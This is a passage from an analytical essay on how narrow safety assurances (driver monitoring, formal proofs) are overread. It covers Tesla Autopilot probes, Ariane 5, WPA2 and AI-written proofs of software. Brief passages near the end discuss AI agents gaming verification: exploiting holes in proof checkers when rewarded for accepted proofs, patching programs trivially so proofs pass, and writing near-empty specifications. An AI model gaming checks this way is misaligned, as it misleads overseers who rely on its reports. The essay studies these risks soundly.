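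These drivers had passed Tesla's checks that they were engaged. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 early cases in which the car detected hands on the wheel, but the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. Four of those cars never gave an attention warning.

Only the 145 low-grip crashes were explicitly outside Tesla's recommended conditions. NHTSA's published summary doesn't sort the others by type of road, so the investigation is better evidence of driver complacency than of use outside the system's operating domain.

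NHTSA concluded that weak checks on drivers, combined with a system that would operate almost anywhere, had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This amounts to a finding of false assurance, and NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" contributed to it. But the crash data don't show what drivers believed. Some Tesla drivers may have known the system's limits and stopped watching anyway, just as the students in Skitka's simulator failed to check their automatic aid even though they underrated it.

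### The recall, and whether it worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars in the United States with Autopilot, and changed their software remotely. The recall was partly meant to address drivers' ability to engage Autopilot off the motorway. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), drivers could still use it there, but Tesla demanded more attention from them as they approached traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla also enlarged the warnings and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. It added an optional setting for drivers who turned off the automatic steering by accident. With the setting on, the cruise control switched off too, and the car slowed noticeably, which alerted the driver to take over. Drivers could turn the setting off again even while the car was moving.

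NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall the day it closed the original case. It had already found 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the new software. Its engineers also tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began.

Those 20 crashes are hard to interpret. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month, but that count was preliminary and covered only cars that had already installed the update, and neither figure accounts for miles driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would permit a fairer comparison, but it doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. The update has reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall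 Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the car has reached it. A digital map makes it fairly easy to detect the type of road, but fog and glare are much harder to detect. Tesla's more advanced system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to recognise when they can't see properly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and reports that in those it reviewed, the software missed the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, and *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) says the case could lead to a recall of 3.2 million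 vehicles.

A verified controller could have the same difficulty. The car in the safe-distance proof can measure its own speed, but it can't inspect the brakes of the car in front, so it can't check beforehand that the other car won't brake harder than the proof assumes.

### From crashes to crash rates

Investigators are good at establishing what happened in a particular crash. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but Condon reports that data from the car showed he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

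The investigators don't see the journeys on which someone relied on the system just as heavily and got home safely. Suppose that drivers were inattentive in a fraction $q$ of crashes, and that they are inattentive for a fraction $b$ of all the time they use the system. Then

$$\frac{\text{crash rate when inattentive}}{\text{crash rate when attentive}} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{b/(1-b)}$$

If $q$ is 80 per cent and $b$ is 20 per cent, inattention multiplies the crash rate by 16. If $b$ is 70 per cent, it multiplies it by only 1.7. Investigators can estimate $q$ from crash files, but not $b$. The files also can't show whether the automation made drivers less attentive, since people look at their phones in ordinary cars too.

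Even the count of crashes is incomplete. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation, but they can report only the ones they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened. Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, accounts for about 85 per cent of all the incidents reported from July 2021 to December 2025, so the totals are a poor guide to which company's system is safest.

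The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The study compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After allowing for other differences, such as better headlights, Cicchino found that partial automation did not lower crash rates and concluded that it is a convenience feature rather than a safety feature.

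This is good evidence against a large benefit, but the comparison could miss a small one. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and drivers use these systems for only part of their mileage. If they used one for a fifth of their miles and it cut crashes by 20 per cent on those miles, the overall rate would fall by 4 per cent. The comparison also can't show whether a system never helped or whether drivers cancelled its benefit by paying less attention.

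In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent 20 people in Massachusetts cars fitted with cameras to measure attention directly. Ten of the drivers had a Volvo with automatic steering. After a month, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase is consistent with the laboratory work on complacency.

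*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) reports more reassuring behaviour. The researchers recorded 21 Teslas over 323,384 miles, about a third of which were driven on Autopilot, and judged that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to take over when they had to. Those drivers often met tricky situations, which may have kept them watchful. A more reliable system would give its drivers less practice. The drivers in the study were also Tesla owners who knew that cameras were filming them.

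A third study helps explain how drivers can pass a car's checks while paying little attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The number of warnings that escalated because the driver didn't respond fell by 64 per cent between the first week and the last. But the drivers also spent more time on other things between warnings, so the fall doesn't show that they had become more attentive. They had learned how quickly they needed to touch the wheel, and did so before going back to what they were doing.

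Similarly, if a contract specifies only how many people must watch a verified AI system, a company could meet the requirement by keeping that many people at their desks and giving them other work.

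## Case histories: sound analyses applied beyond their scope

Some ordinary drivers relied too much on Autopilot and BlueCruise. Professional engineers have made a similar mistake by trusting proofs and analyses that covered less than they needed. Three cases (a microprocessor, a rocket and the security of Wi-Fi) are documented well enough to show what the engineers had established and where it stopped applying. In a fourth case, a driverless metro line in Paris, engineers replaced some of their tests with proofs, and this seems to have worked.

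### VIPER

In the mid-1980s, three engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for jobs such as controlling aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple so that people could reason about it mathematically, and made it stop whenever it detected an error. They described it at four levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to a circuit of logic gates, and set out to prove that the circuit met the specification.

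Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explained how far the machine-checked proofs went, having done them herself at the University of Cambridge. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed the whole chain of argument for NASA, and MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, told the history. Together they give this picture:

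| Link in the chain | What people established | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the instruction set to the stages of processing an instruction | A complete machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Any check of the arithmetic, because one unexamined symbol stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels |
| From the instruction set to the chip's main components | What each instruction does to the registers, in over seven million steps | A proof that these results match the instruction set |
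| From the main components to the logic gates | Agreement in simulations with more than 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and a check of the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit rather than 4-bit slices of it |

Even a finished chain of proofs would have left out some of VIPER's safety features. The top-level specification described only how the processor fetches and carries out instructions, not what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the chip stops itself because the memory has failed to respond. Cohn had to assume that neither event occurred while an instruction was running, so a chip with a faulty reset could have passed every proof.

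The proofs did find mistakes. John Cullyer, who led the design team, had spent three weeks proving the first link by hand. Cohn took six months to prove it by machine, and discovered that the second-level description was wrong. It checked whether the *previous* instruction was legal, instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had written that description only for the proof. This shows how loosely the proofs were connected to the product. Cohn thought the manufacturers had probably worked from different design documents, and the chips were already on the market by the time she started on the second link.

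According to MacKenzie, the RSRE team said in its main account of the design that part of the proof was still unfinished. Journalists and advertisers left out that qualification when they repeated the claim. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" in an article that MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, dates to October 1986. The only proof of the first link at that time was Cullyer's, which Cohn's discovery later invalidated. In later promotional material, advertisers promised "a proof that the chip conforms to [the formal specification]".

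Cohn had two objections to such claims. One was Fetzer's point about physical objects, though she was willing to put the error down to loose wording. The other, more damaging objection was that a 1988 advertisement referred to a proof about the logic gates when, as far as she knew, no formal proof had got anywhere near them. In the VIPER case, people therefore mistook a narrow proof for a broad one and also described an unfinished proof as finished. Cohn warned that the word "verified" must not give anyone "a false sense of security", and guessed that correctness of such an abstract kind contributed only a little to the reliability of real systems.

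Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified, although its designers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. The reviewers' company was developing its own verified processor, so they had an interest in the answer. But Cullyer seems to have accepted their criticisms, since he repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft. In a foreword to the published review, his colleague John Kershaw acknowledged that the proof was incomplete and said the team's confidence rested on careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. *VIPER project*, a report reviewing the work, also described "a partial proof of correctness" and traced most of the problems to the places where one description language met another.

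By then, a small firm called Charter Technologies had put much of its limited capital into selling software and equipment for VIPER under licence from the ministry. Sales were poor. In January 1991 Charter sued, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it. Charter had made the claim too. Cohn found the promise of a proof that the chip conforms to its specification in two places, and one was a Charter brochure from December 1987. (The other was a registration form for a VIPER conference at the RSRE.)

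It isn't clear that the exaggeration ruined Charter. MacKenzie points out that customers preferred familiar processors, even ones with known bugs, and that VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. By the time of the lawsuit, only one defence project and a system for controlling signals at Australian railway crossings had adopted it. When MacKenzie wrote, nobody had found a bug in the chips.

There is also no record of a customer dropping a safeguard because VIPER was "proved". The designers themselves added safeguards. They had two firms make the chip by different processes, and they produced a version that runs in pairs, with each chip checking the other. The case is good evidence that false assurance can spread through trade literature and the press, but it is no evidence of risk compensation.

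### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The cause was an error in software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never caused a failure. The engineers had an analysis and a good record, both of which applied to the older rocket, but no formal proof that the software was safe.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. This part gave meaningful results only before lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't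 need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software converted some numbers into 16-bit integers, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed.

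This was correct on Ariane 4, because the horizontal bias could not reach the limit while the alignment software was running. But Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast. If the horizontal bias grows in proportion to speed, even a fivefold margin on Ariane 4 would have disappeared on Ariane 5.

The rest took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the standby unit tried to convert a horizontal bias that was too large. It shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error.
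2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same, since it was running the same software on the same flight.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
4. At about 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. Its boosters began to tear away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

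Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because the spare will probably still work. But a spare running the same software doesn't protect against a software error. The board found that Ariane's engineers had treated software as correct until somebody showed it to be at fault, and recommended that they assume the opposite.

The engineers' analysis may not have been sound even for Ariane 4. Their conclusion was true of that rocket, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, so they may not have worked out why it was true. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, which made the assumption very hard for an outside reviewer to spot. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier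 had nothing to compare the assumption with.

A formal proof could have helped here. Proving that the conversion never overflows requires writing down a bound on the horizontal bias, and an engineer on the Ariane 5 project could then have checked the new trajectory against that bound, though perhaps nobody would have. The board wanted every critical device to come with a declaration of its operating restrictions, much as certificates for some operating systems do, and thought such a declaration would have revealed the mismatch.

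The best evidence of changed behaviour is the engineers' 1992 decision to use software models of the measuring units in the project's facility for simulating complete flights. The original plan was to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. The engineers' first reason for the change was that the units should count as fully qualified, having passed their own tests. Those tests had been rigorous about matters such as the physical environment, but had never included the Ariane 5 flight path. The board concluded that the simulations could have detected the fault if they had included the real units.

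So an assurance with a limited scope was one reason engineers dropped a test that might have saved the rocket. This is a kind of organisational complacency that the laboratory experiments on monitoring could not show. The engineers also doubted that artificial signals would be precise enough, wanted to simulate failures that real units couldn't imitate, and faced a timing mismatch between the units and the simulator. The board considered all their arguments technically valid, but thought the engineers had missed the purpose of a system test, which is to check the whole system in its new use. The report does not show whether the engineers would have kept the real units if they had trusted them less.

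### WPA2

WPA2 is a security standard that protects Wi-Fi traffic from eavesdroppers. Its "handshake" lets a device and an access point agree on a fresh secret key, and its encryption method then uses that key to scramble each packet of data.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, proved that the handshake does its job: the key stays secret, and each side can be sure whom it is dealing with. Other researchers had proved that the encryption method is secure as long as the key is secret and no packet number is ever used twice with the same key. Write $S$ for "the key is secret", $N$ for "no packet number repeats under one key" and $P$ for "the traffic is private". The two results are then

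$$S \qquad \text{and} \qquad (S \wedge N) \Rightarrow P$$

Deriving $P$ from these also requires $N$, which nobody had established. The model of the handshake ended once the two sides had agreed on a key. It didn't describe when a device should start using the key, or require that it do so only once. Starting again with the same key resets the packet numbers, which makes $N$ false.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could cause this on most devices they tested. They called it a key reinstallation attack and said that it did not contradict any of the properties that He and colleagues had proved. That seems right, since the attacker doesn't learn the key the two sides agreed on. The attacker doesn't learn the network's password either, so users did not need to change it. The proved properties still held and limited the damage, but they did not include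 the privacy of Wi-Fi traffic.

The cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how a flaw could survive so long in a protocol with a security proof. He answered that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. He thought this was because the number of cases grows exponentially as protocols get more complicated. A commenter on the article disagreed, arguing that combining the proofs would have been easy and would have exposed the flaw, if the standards body had required a proof before approving WPA2. If the commenter is right, composing proofs mainly requires assigning someone to do it, rather than the better tools that Green's explanation implies.

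There is some evidence that people believed more than the proof showed. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a set of slides for an industry meeting, Vanhoef (2017) recalled that the handshake had "appeared to be secure", partly because of the proof and partly because more than a decade had passed without an attack. Changhua He and colleagues, who published the proof, had also written in their abstract that it held for various "implementation and configuration options". A reader could easily take that to include whatever a real device did with its key.

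But no one seems to have shown that the proof made anybody less careful. Green gave several reasons for the flaw's survival that are unrelated to overconfidence. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes the standard, developed it in private meetings and made it hard for outside researchers to obtain. The standard also had no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to piece one together from scattered pseudocode. The flaw might have lasted just as long without a published proof. Vanhoef came across the flaw while rereading one operating system's Wi-Fi code to check a claim in a different paper.

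### Paris Metro Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The manufacturer, Matra Transport International, wrote the safety-critical part of the control software using the B method, in which engineers start from a mathematical specification, turn it into a program in small steps and prove that each step preserves the specified behaviour. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, reported in 2006 that the engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of ordinary program code, and had to prove 27,800 statements. Software proved 92 per cent of these automatically, and people guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so in about seven months.

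Because of the proofs, the engineers did no unit tests on this software, which would have checked each small piece of the program separately, but they still tested the system as a whole. In 2007 Thierry Lecomte and colleagues reported that the safety software was still in its first version and that nobody had found a bug in it.

This is a good record, but the people reporting it have a stake in it, since Lecomte's company sells tools and services for the B method. It is also weaker statistical evidence than it might seem, because if faults appear at a constant rate, nine years without one is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a rate as high as one every three years. The proofs, and how the engineers used them, are much stronger reasons to trust the software than the nine years without a fault.

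The most important thing the railway engineers got right was probably their choice of which tests to drop. They dropped unit tests, which check whether a piece of code meets its specification, because the proofs had established this for every possible input. They kept the tests of the whole railway, which check whether the specification is right and whether real trains and signals behave as it assumes. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the engineers relied on tests of the measuring units in isolation instead of testing how the units would behave on a particular flight.

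The operating domain was also fixed and closely controlled. The trains run on their own tracks, mostly in tunnels, and platform doors keep passengers off the rails. The designers knew which trains and signals the software would deal with. A metro train can usually stop and wait when something goes wrong, so the system has a safe response to many events that the proof doesn't cover. A rocket in flight can't stop and wait, which is why a shutdown that would have been cautious on a train led to the loss of Ariane 5.

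Finally, one organisation was responsible for the proof's assumptions. RATP, the public company that runs the Metro, ordered the software, did its own checks of it and operates the line. Anyone adding a station or a new type of train would have to go through the company that had accepted the proof. With WPA2, one group wrote the standard, another proved properties of it, and many manufacturers built products from it, so no one was specifically responsible for checking how the parts fitted together. VIPER's designers, verifiers and manufacturers were almost as loosely connected.

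However, a single accountable customer is not enough. The Ariane programme had formal reviews at every level, and the inquiry board praised the quality of its engineering and documents. The partners jointly decided which variables to leave unprotected and agreed to omit the trajectory. We also cannot tell from one success which of Line 14's advantages mattered most. An AI system that controls a single warehouse could have nearly all of these advantages, but a general-purpose assistant has hardly any, because its users give it new kinds of work every day and no operator controls its surroundings.

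### Successes rarely get an inquiry

Ariane 5 and Line 14 are the only two of these cases in which engineers are known to have dropped tests because of an assurance they already had. Dropping the tests contributed to a disaster with Ariane 5 and apparently did no harm on Line 14. The WPA2 case shows only that an unproved assumption was false. In the VIPER case, people made and repeated an exaggerated claim, and a firm invested in the product and lost its money, but the case does not show anyone taking a physical risk.

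We can't estimate from these four cases how often narrow proofs do harm, because people investigate failures more often than successes. Suppose 100 projects replace some of their tests with proofs and two of them fail badly. If both failures lead to public inquiries, but only one success in 50 gets a detailed write-up, a researcher will find two failures and about two successes. The failure rate will appear to be 50 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

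The same thing can happen within a single case. Ariane's engineers left two other variables unprotected for the same kinds of reasons as the horizontal bias, and the board reported no fault in their reasoning about those two. There would have been no report on the horizontal bias either if the rocket had gained horizontal speed more slowly.

The bias can also go the other way, because companies like to publicise projects that went well and have little reason to mention a bug they found and quietly fixed, or a test they cancelled and later regretted. Researchers who systematically search verified software for bugs avoid part of this problem, because they choose the software before they know what they will find. But to learn whether a proof led anyone to cancel a test, they would also need test plans from before and after the proof, including plans from projects where nothing went wrong.

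## Audits of verified software: where the errors were

Researchers audit verified software by looking for faults in programs described as proved correct and tracing each fault to its source. A fault may lie in the part the proof covers, in the specification, in the trusted base, or in code that has no proof. Only a fault in the proved part would mean the proof itself had failed.

An audit of this kind examines only code. If it finds that the proofs about a piece of software cover a tenth of it, people could wrongly assume that much of the rest was proved too, but the audit doesn't show that anyone did.

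Most of the audits below rely on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and watching for crashes or wrong answers. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes moving from proofs to fuzzing because fuzzing "just works" on very large programs. He also warns that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends on how reliable the program already was, as well as on the quality of the fuzzer. A clean result is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the program is free of bugs.

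### CompCert and three distributed systems

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that the translated program behaves as the original does. Donaldson counts 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq, now called Rocq. About 6,000 are the compiler, 32,000 are the proof, and the other 4,000 define what programs mean in the languages involved. A reader who trusts the proof checker can skip the 32,000 lines of proof, but somebody has to check that the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions match the real ones.

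In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They also found bugs in CompCert, but the ones that made it translate programs wrongly were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. After CompCert's developers fixed those, the researchers found no wrong translations in six years of processor time.

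The testers did find one fault that involved the proved part. CompCert sometimes produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof didn't rule this out because it relied on a model of the processor that, unlike the real one, put no limit on the size of the number. The next tool in the chain rejected the bad instructions, so nobody got a faulty program.

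Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington audited three verified distributed systems in 2017. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. They found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, some of which could crash a server or give clients wrong results:

| Where the fault lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
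| The proved protocols | 0 |
| The specifications | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |

Finding zero protocol bugs is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The other rows show that bugs remained elsewhere in the system. More than two-thirds were in a thin layer of linking code, which gives a tester a good idea of where to look. A manager who cancelled testing because the system was "verified" would have cancelled tests that were still needed.

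### lean-zip

Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. One of its main theorems states that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. This is a useful property, although on its own it would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged. It also doesn't cover a file that an attacker has written by hand, because such a file never came out of the compressor. (lean-zip has other proofs as well, including some about the compression format and its checksums.)

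In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, the blogger set an AI agent to attack the library. He first deleted the theorems and documentation because he thought the agent might give up early if it knew that the code "had no bugs". He was worried that an AI auditor could become complacent, but he didn't test whether the agent would have searched less with them left in.

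The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory faults in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

The first was in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$. It does the sum in 64 bits, so the total wraps round to zero when it reaches $2^{64}$, as a car's odometer does. If a program asks for $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, the runtime reserves

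$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) - 2^{64} = 23$$

bytes, and then allows the program to read far more data than that into them. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of fault that attackers often exploit. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when the blogger reported it.

The second bug was in lean-zip's own code for opening ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records the size of the data it contains, and the code used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes would make lean-zip run out of memory and crash. An attacker could also use the unchecked number to reach the overflow in the runtime. Comparing the recorded size with the actual size of the file would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but the runtime would still have been faulty.

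kirancodes.me compares this with CompCert, where the faults also turned up where proof was lacking. The comparison is fair, but the absence of memory faults isn't strong evidence for lean-zip's *theorems*. Lean itself prevents most memory errors, so an unproved Lean program might have done nearly as well. A sharper test of the theorems would have been to compress millions of files and see whether any came back changed. The number of runs also matters less than it seems. An input chosen at random would almost never contain a number close enough to $2^{64}$ to trigger the overflow, and fuzzers find such bugs because they try extreme values on purpose.

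### When the checker or the machine model is wrong

The faulty part of Lean runs programs. A separate part, the kernel, checks proofs, and an error there could be worse because it might let somebody "prove" a false statement. Such errors do happen. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found an average of one critical bug in Coq every year.

An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit a bug in the proof checker by accident, because these bugs usually need an odd combination of features. It is less clear that this will hold when AI agents write the proofs. A developer who rewards an agent for every proof the checker accepts also rewards it for finding holes in the checker. Running each proof through a second, separately written checker would catch many such cases.

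The mathematical description of the hardware can be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it. It also exposed a bug in the standard formal model of RISC-V, a family of processors, and another in the tool that translates that model into Lean. Other people's proofs may rely on the same model. Attempting a proof is a fairly good way to audit its assumptions, because whoever attempts it has to use every one of them.

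The xv6 proofs have a clearly stated scope. They show that the system doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. They don't show that every program will eventually get its turn to run, or that one program can't read another's data. Many people would expect at least the second from "a verified operating system."

Fuzzing can also test the trusted base directly. *Keel* (2026) presents a small proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and has itself been proved sound. Its developers still ran it on about 64 million corrupted certificates, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. They note that fuzzing adds nothing to a proof but does test the proof's assumptions, such as how a real compiler and real memory behave. Similarly, the engineers of Paris's Line 14 dropped unit tests but kept testing the whole railway.

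### The guarantee for 123 libraries

Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about twenty person-years. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. A library is a collection of functions that other programs call, for example to read an image or decompress a file.

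Writing the specification is usually the hard part of such a project, but here it took the companies little work. The libraries were part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had small test programs that feed it random data. For each test program, the companies' specification was that it never crashes, whatever data it receives. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker checked them. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version. To discourage it from rewriting programs so that they trivially couldn't crash, the companies penalised patches and kept a record of them for review.

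Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) set out what the proofs cover. Each clause leaves something out:

| Clause of the guarantee | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| One of 239 test programs ends normally | Programs that use the library in other ways |
| It has no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong answers that the test doesn't check for |
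| The input is smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The program runs on a single thread | Faults that appear only when several threads share data |
| It runs on modelled RISC-V hardware and a modelled Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Versions compiled for other processors, and any errors in the models |
| The library includes any patches Claude made | Copies that nobody has patched |

Most of these limits are easy to state, and some are probably temporary. The companies can raise the 64 MB bound by changing a setting and redoing the proof. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V, but a week after the announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar proof for a program compiled for x86, a much more common type of processor.

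The first row is the most important. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a small made-up library that reads data from a buffer, a block of memory holding $n$ bytes. It keeps track of its position $p$, and a program can ask for the next $\ell$ bytes. The library should never copy more than the $n - p$ bytes that remain, but because of a bug it limits the request to $n$ instead. It therefore stays inside the buffer only if

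$$p + \min(\ell, n) \le n$$

The test program opens the buffer, reads once and closes it. On the first read $p = 0$, so the condition always holds, and one can prove that the test doesn't crash on any input. Suppose another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte buffer and then tries to read 40 more. On the second read $p = 40$, and the library copies up to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is the normal way to use such a library, so the error is not in that program.

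Lim and colleagues measured this gap in 29 of the libraries with published proofs by counting the share of each library's public functions that the test programs call. The average was 22.1 per cent, but a few well-covered libraries raise it, and the median of their figures is only 9.4 per cent. The share was 58 per cent for the compression library zlib and 6.5 per cent for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Even for the two libraries that reached 100 per cent, the test may call the functions in only one order.

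The proofs probably cover more than 22 per cent of the risk, because people who write these tests tend to pick the functions that handle untrusted data, where an attack is most likely to start. Lim and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, which uses longer test programs that can call a library's functions in any permitted order. These programs reached 89.3 per cent of functions on average. Nobody has proved them crash-free yet, and that will be much harder. But the gap in coverage isn't only theoretical, because the researchers found new bugs when they ran the programs as ordinary tests.

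The original proofs were still useful. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that only an input of tens of megabytes would trigger and that fuzzing would probably miss. For the test programs themselves, the proofs are far stronger evidence than years of fuzzing.

Public descriptions of the work varied in how clearly they stated its limits. The summary of Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude proved "security properties in the compiled code" of the 123 libraries. This is accurate, but a reader could think it covers all of the code. The headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) shortens the claim to "Verify 123 Open Source Libraries". A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), opens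 with proofs that the libraries have no memory errors and gives the limits on processor and input size a paragraph later. EconoTimes stated in its headline that the work was restricted to particular entry points, and told readers that it doesn't establish that the libraries have no other bugs.

Lim and colleagues warn that a "verified" label on such a library can create "a false sense of assurance", but they didn't ask any users what they believed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells verification, offers a little anecdotal evidence. After an Anthropic engineer reported online that Claude had found bugs by modelling code in Lean, some readers took this to mean that verification was now "a prompt away". Others made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole thing.

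### Proofs of very little

With the test programs, Claude at least had something definite to prove. When an AI system writes both the program and the claim about it, the claim can be almost empty. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used a published method for getting a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and generated ten programs for each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval.

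| What they counted | Programs |
|---|---|
| Written | 1,640 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 1,625 (99.1%) |
| Accepted, with any statement of what the result should be | 86 (5.3% of those accepted) |
| Accepted, with a statement that refers to a named specification | About 31 (1.9% of those accepted) |

Nearly 95 per cent of the accepted programs contained no claim about the result for the verifier to check, though it still checked other things, such as that the program would finish. A headline figure of "99 per cent verified" would have been true, but a buyer could have learned almost nothing from it about whether the programs gave the right answers. The evidence that most of them did came not from the proofs but from HumanEval's ordinary tests, which 92.6 per cent of all the programs passed.

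Vempaty and colleagues qualify the 1.9 per cent figure by noting that a program can fail their check and still have a meaningful proof. If a function should double a number, a programmer can write "the result equals $2x$" directly beside it, which is a good specification but doesn't refer to a named one. A named specification can also be worthless, for instance if it is true of every possible output. They add that the instructions they copied from the original method included an example with no claim about the result, which the model may have followed. They therefore blame the practice of reporting one verification figure, not the method. The result shows that a verifier can accept a program when very little has been proved about it, but not how often AI-written proofs in general are empty.

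Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. For the list [5, 3, 7], the right answer is 7. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the verifier will correctly accept the proof. The table adds two stronger specifications that are still too weak.

| What the specification requires | A wrong program that satisfies it | Its answer for [5, 3, 7] |
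|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always return 0 | 0 |
| The result isn't negative | Always return 0 | 0 |
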